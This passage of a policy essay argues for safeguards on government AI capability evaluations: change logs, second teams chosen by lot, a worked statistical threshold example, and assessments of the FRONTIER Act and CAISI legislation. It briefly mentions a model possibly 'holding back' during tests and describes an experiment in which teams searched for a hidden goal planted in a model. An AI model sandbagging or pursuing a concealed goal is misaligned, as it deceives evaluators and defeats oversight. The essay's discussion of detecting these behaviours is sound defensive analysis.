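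### Changes, second opinions and complaints

From the first draft onward, the evaluator logs every substantive change, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever asked for it. Officials may ask as many questions as they like, but the evaluator logs those too, so readers can see when officials keep asking the same one. The log also includes informal contacts, including any with the White House. Testers who fear for their jobs may leave out phone calls, so they need a way to make confidential entries.

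A second team then repeats some of the tests. Someone with no stake in the result should choose this team before anyone knows the first team's score, perhaps by lot from a list of qualified groups. Otherwise it could become another Team B, picked for its opinions. The second team should check a random sample of findings. If it checks only the findings that officials dislike, it will correct mistakes in one direction and leave the rest.

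The team must itself be able to run the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence. Classified tests could go to the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed as outside assessors for Order 14409, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

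Testers also need an official outside their chain of command to hear their complaints. The ODNI ombuds is not independent enough, because it reports to the deputy director who applies the standards. At an AI evaluator, this official should report to Congress, have access to the plan, the drafts and the log, and be able to attach a note to a disputed finding within days.

### An invented example

Suppose the plan concerns a class of hacking tasks, and a model crosses the threshold if its true success rate is at least 50% with the best elicitation the testers can manage on a fixed budget. The true rate is what the model would achieve over an unlimited number of such tasks, which testers must estimate from a sample.

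In the first round, the testers use standard tools and the model solves 27 of 60 tasks, or 45%. The 95% interval is about 33% to 58%, so the true rate could be above or below 50%. To estimate the probability that it is above 50%, the testers use a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the test. After *s* successes in *n* tasks, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s* + 1) distribution, here Beta(28, 34). About 22% of that distribution lies above 50%, and ICD 203 calls a 22% probability "unlikely".

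The finding could then read: "The model is unlikely (22%) to have reached the threshold. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because we have used only standard tools." The 22% covers the uncertainty from sampling 60 tasks. The finding's second sentence should cover doubts about elicitation, whether the tasks resemble real attacks, and whether the model was holding back.

The testers then improve their prompts and tools on practice tasks and run the same model on 60 new tasks from the same pool. It solves 33, or 55%. The distribution becomes Beta(34, 28), and the chance that the model is over the threshold rises to about 78%, or "likely". Six more solved tasks reverse the finding, although the model is the same. The plan defines the threshold by the best elicitation, so this result replaces the first one.

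Officials still need a rule for acting on these numbers. They could act if the model is more likely than not to be over the threshold, or they could act unless the testers put the probability of this below 5%.

| Result | Chance that the model is over the line | "Act if more likely than not" | "Act unless ruled out at 5%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 60 | 22% (unlikely) | Do not act | Act |
| 33 of 60 | 78% (likely) | Act | Act |

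The two rules give different answers for the first result, and more statistical work can't show which is right. The 5% rule makes sense if a missed danger is about 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. Officials have to judge how the two harms compare, and they should be accountable for that judgment.

The 5% rule is hard to meet in a short test, because the model would have to solve no more than 23 of the 60 tasks to pass. A longer test makes it easier to meet. If the model had solved 135 of 300 tasks, which is also 45%, the chance would be about 4% and the model would pass under both rules.

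The choice of prior can also change the finding. Suppose an earlier model had solved only 18 of 60 tasks, and the testers counted that result at half weight. The first-round figure would fall from 22% to about 3%, and the 5% rule would clear the model. That prior might be reasonable, but the testers have to choose it in the plan.

### Moving the result without falsifying a number

An official could change the outcome of this example in either direction while reporting every score accurately.

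| What the official does | Effect | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops work after the first round, citing the schedule | The finding stays at 22% | The plan, which promised stronger elicitation |
| Raises the threshold to 60% after the second round | 78% becomes 21% | The plan and its published hash |
| Lowers the threshold to 40% after the first round | 22% becomes 79% | The plan and its published hash |
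| Gets six tasks the model failed in the first round thrown out as unfair | 27 of 54 solved, so 22% becomes 50% | The log of changes |
| Adds the two rounds together | 60 of 120 solved, so 78% becomes 50% | The calculation fixed in the plan |
| Announces after the first round that testers "could not rule out" the capability | The public never sees the 22% | The rule that every version keeps the likelihood |
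| Chooses the rule for acting after seeing the 22% | The decision changes and the finding does not | The rule for acting, announced in advance |

An official can also get a lower score by asking for retests. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% would solve 27 or fewer of 60 tasks in about one test out of four. An official who asks for four tests has about a 70% chance of getting at least one such score, and could then publish only that one. The plan should therefore fix the number of tests, and the evaluator should report all of them.

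Some of these moves are occasionally right. If six tasks really are faulty, the testers should drop them. The log still records who raised the problem and when, and the finding can give the result with and without the disputed tasks.

None of these rules covers an official who never commissions the test or who sets a threshold that no model will reach. Locking in a bad threshold in advance also protects it from correction. The best remedy is to publish thresholds, as OpenAI does and the White House doesn't, so that outsiders can object before there is a result.

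### Writing CAISI into law

PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but no statute gives it that status. A House bill would at least give it a legal basis. Members introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and the House Science Committee approved an amended version 29–0 a week later. Republican Todd Young sponsors a similar Senate bill, with Democrat Maria Cantwell as a co-sponsor.

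Such a law would make CAISI harder to abolish, and Transformer expects it to help insulate CAISI from political influence. But the June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would do little to protect findings. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director through an under secretary, and the draft doesn't limit the director's removal. The director could choose whether to publish an evaluation, so officials could again tell CAISI to stop publishing.

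CAISI would also need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had provided, so the developer could block publication of much of the evidence for an unfavourable finding. The draft exempts this information from the Freedom of Information Act and bars governments from using it to regulate the developer's related activities. These clauses may encourage companies to keep volunteering their models, but they make it harder for outsiders to check a finding against its evidence.

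A clause letting the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office would keep a Commerce Secretary from quietly holding them back. Sending the same assessments to Congress would be a better safeguard, because in 2026 the pressure on CAISI came partly from the White House.

The draft authorises $20 million a year, twice CAISI's regular appropriation, and would expire after five years. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. Transformer reports that a House budget rule had capped the figure at $20 million.

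Congress could go further by protecting the director from removal without good cause and requiring CAISI to publish its findings. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

### Licensed private verifiers

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan want private organisations to do much of the checking. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it was still in House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license verifiers. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each have to hire one to assess their safety practices at least every six months.

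Several clauses in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) match the procedure set out above. The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so neither can edit it first. The report must describe any limits on the verifier's access. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and explain the redactions, and both sides must keep the supporting material for five years. The government can order another assessment to reproduce a finding, although officials could use that power selectively against findings they dislike.

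The bill is weaker on keeping findings separate from decisions. Verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. That is a political judgment as much as a technical one. Two verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the precautions are good enough, because they value the benefits differently.

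It also gives verifiers uneven protection. They would have broad immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. As worded, the immunity does not seem to cover a developer's lawsuit over a false alarm, which would encourage verifiers to clear models. But a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which would make verifiers more cautious about clearing models, and nobody can predict which incentive would be stronger.

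Daniel King, who supports the bill and works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, emphasises that developers would choose and hire their own verifier. He expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. But developers may also want a verifier known for being lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another. Licensing would limit such shopping around but probably not prevent it.

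Private verifiers would be free of direct orders, but they would still depend on a political appointee, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary who grants and revokes their licences. The Secretary could also suspend a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", but would have to put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons. If that rule had existed in June, the government would have had to explain why it considered Fable dangerous.

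The rule has two gaps, however. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods that bear on the question, so a Secretary who publishes no methods would not have to prepare one. The Secretary must also consult the under secretary but can reject the advice, and the bill does not require the order to record the disagreement. Congress could close both gaps by adding one sentence for each.

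State laws offer a way to audit AI developers without relying on the federal government. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual audits by financially independent auditors, while California has created a voluntary designation for verifiers. A Commerce Secretary who wants a company cleared has no power over an Illinois auditor's report. But King notes that the FRONTIER Act would override new state rules on auditing, which would prevent other states from taking this approach.

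Senate proposals are less developed. Cantwell's October framework would have the government and outside groups test models continuously, but Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework has no legislative text yet. The Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, has called for "independent judges".

### An evaluator outside the executive branch

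The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues for an evaluator that does not answer to the president, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue for nearly the same thing but suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's former scientific advisory body. Both proposals mainly address secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to favour a particular person or group, and an administration has little reason to look for loyalties to itself.

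Their argument also applies to capability findings. The executive branch buys AI models, licenses chip exports and enforces antitrust law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. A company that depends on the government for so much is unlikely to protest publicly if officials misstate a finding about its model.

A congressional evaluator would have some of the independence that CAISI lacks, though the majority party could still politicize it by cutting its budget or choosing which companies it examines. It would be most useful as the second team, because a distorted finding would then stand only if both the White House and Congress went along with it. Getting both to do so would be difficult if different parties controlled them.

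Congress would have to give its evaluator a legal right to access models' weights and training data, as well as the NSA's classified tests. Otherwise the evaluator could do little more than test public models. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed.

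### A clearinghouse to assign and pay evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit private evaluators, fund them from industry fees and assign them to companies. This would address the main weakness of the FRONTIER Act, which is that a developer can choose a lenient verifier. The clearinghouse could also pick the second team.

These fees would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. A compulsory fee would be better, and Kalkar and colleagues propose one modelled on the fees that drug companies pay for the review of new medicines. Companies could object to an assigned evaluator over a documented conflict of interest but could not choose the replacement. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies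 nor the original evaluators could veto.

The clearinghouse would move the political risk to whoever runs it. An administration that controlled the appointments could favour one company by assigning it sympathetic evaluators and assigning hostile ones to its rival, even if every evaluator worked honestly. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a committee whose members serve fixed terms and follow published rules. Assigning evaluators by lot would be simpler and harder to manipulate.

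### Independence and influence

Gates would have objected that decision-makers ignore an evaluator who keeps too far from them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) gives some support to that worry. It collected 1,120 findings by governments, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and judged that 179 of them revealed a significant risk in an identifiable company's models. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. In a slightly larger group of 211 findings, it found 40 with some documented effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action.

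Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it. We also can't tell from the figures whether independence was to blame, because the researchers did not compare independent evaluators with ones closer to those in power. CAISI did not have much influence in June 2026 despite being close to those in power, although Transformer reports that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was briefed on Fable's capabilities and that his office appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown.

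Requiring officials to reply to evaluators' findings would give evaluators more influence without putting them under officials' control. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it will do about each recommendation, and the verifier then has seven days to state whether that is enough. Officials who reject a government evaluator's finding could have a similar deadline for a written reply, so that they could still overrule the finding but not ignore it.

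### Evaluators' own leanings

Protecting evaluators from officials also protects the evaluators' own biases. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that AI evaluators and company staff belong to the same social circles and hold similar views about risk, which could produce a "monoculture". Drawing lots does not help if everyone on the list thinks alike. The list should therefore include people who doubt that AI is especially dangerous as well as people who fear it, provided they are competent.

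Financial conflicts of interest are easier to deal with than ideological ones. An evaluator who owns shares in a company should not test its models, and an evaluating firm should not sell the same company advice on fixing what it finds. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good way to identify political or ideological conflicts. They suggest borrowing from forensic science, where laboratories can slip test cases with known answers into ordinary work. An AI evaluator could do the same with a model whose success rate another group had already measured. If a team repeatedly overrated or underrated such models, its results would reveal its leanings, whatever its members believed.

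Fixed criteria also limit the influence of testers' opinions about AI. If a tester who fears AI and one who loves it agree beforehand on what counts as solving a task, they will reach the same count, such as 27 of 60. Their opinions have more influence on how confident they say they are, so readers should see the reasons for their confidence.

### When officials invoke the rules

A detailed procedure gives officials more ways to attack a finding. The CIA cited its own standards when it withdrew 19 reports in 2026. Similarly, a Commerce Secretary could reject an AI finding because the testers had filed a form late. The FRONTIER Act would also require the department to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete, and AI changes so quickly that someone could make that argument against almost any verifier.

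Anyone who wants to withdraw a finding should therefore have to identify the rule, the mistake and its effect on the result. In the invented example, suppose an official objects that one of the 33 tasks solved in the second round was faulty. Without it, the model has solved 32 of 59, and the chance that it is above the threshold falls from 78% to 74%. That is still "likely", so the finding stands with a correction. If six of the solved tasks were faulty, the result would be 27 of 54 and the chance would be 50%. The evaluator would have to change the finding to "roughly even chance" but would still have no reason to withdraw the document.

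The second team, rather than the official who complained, should make this calculation. The original finding should remain available to everyone who received it, with the objection and the answer attached. An official could still ignore the procedure, but could no longer claim to be enforcing it.
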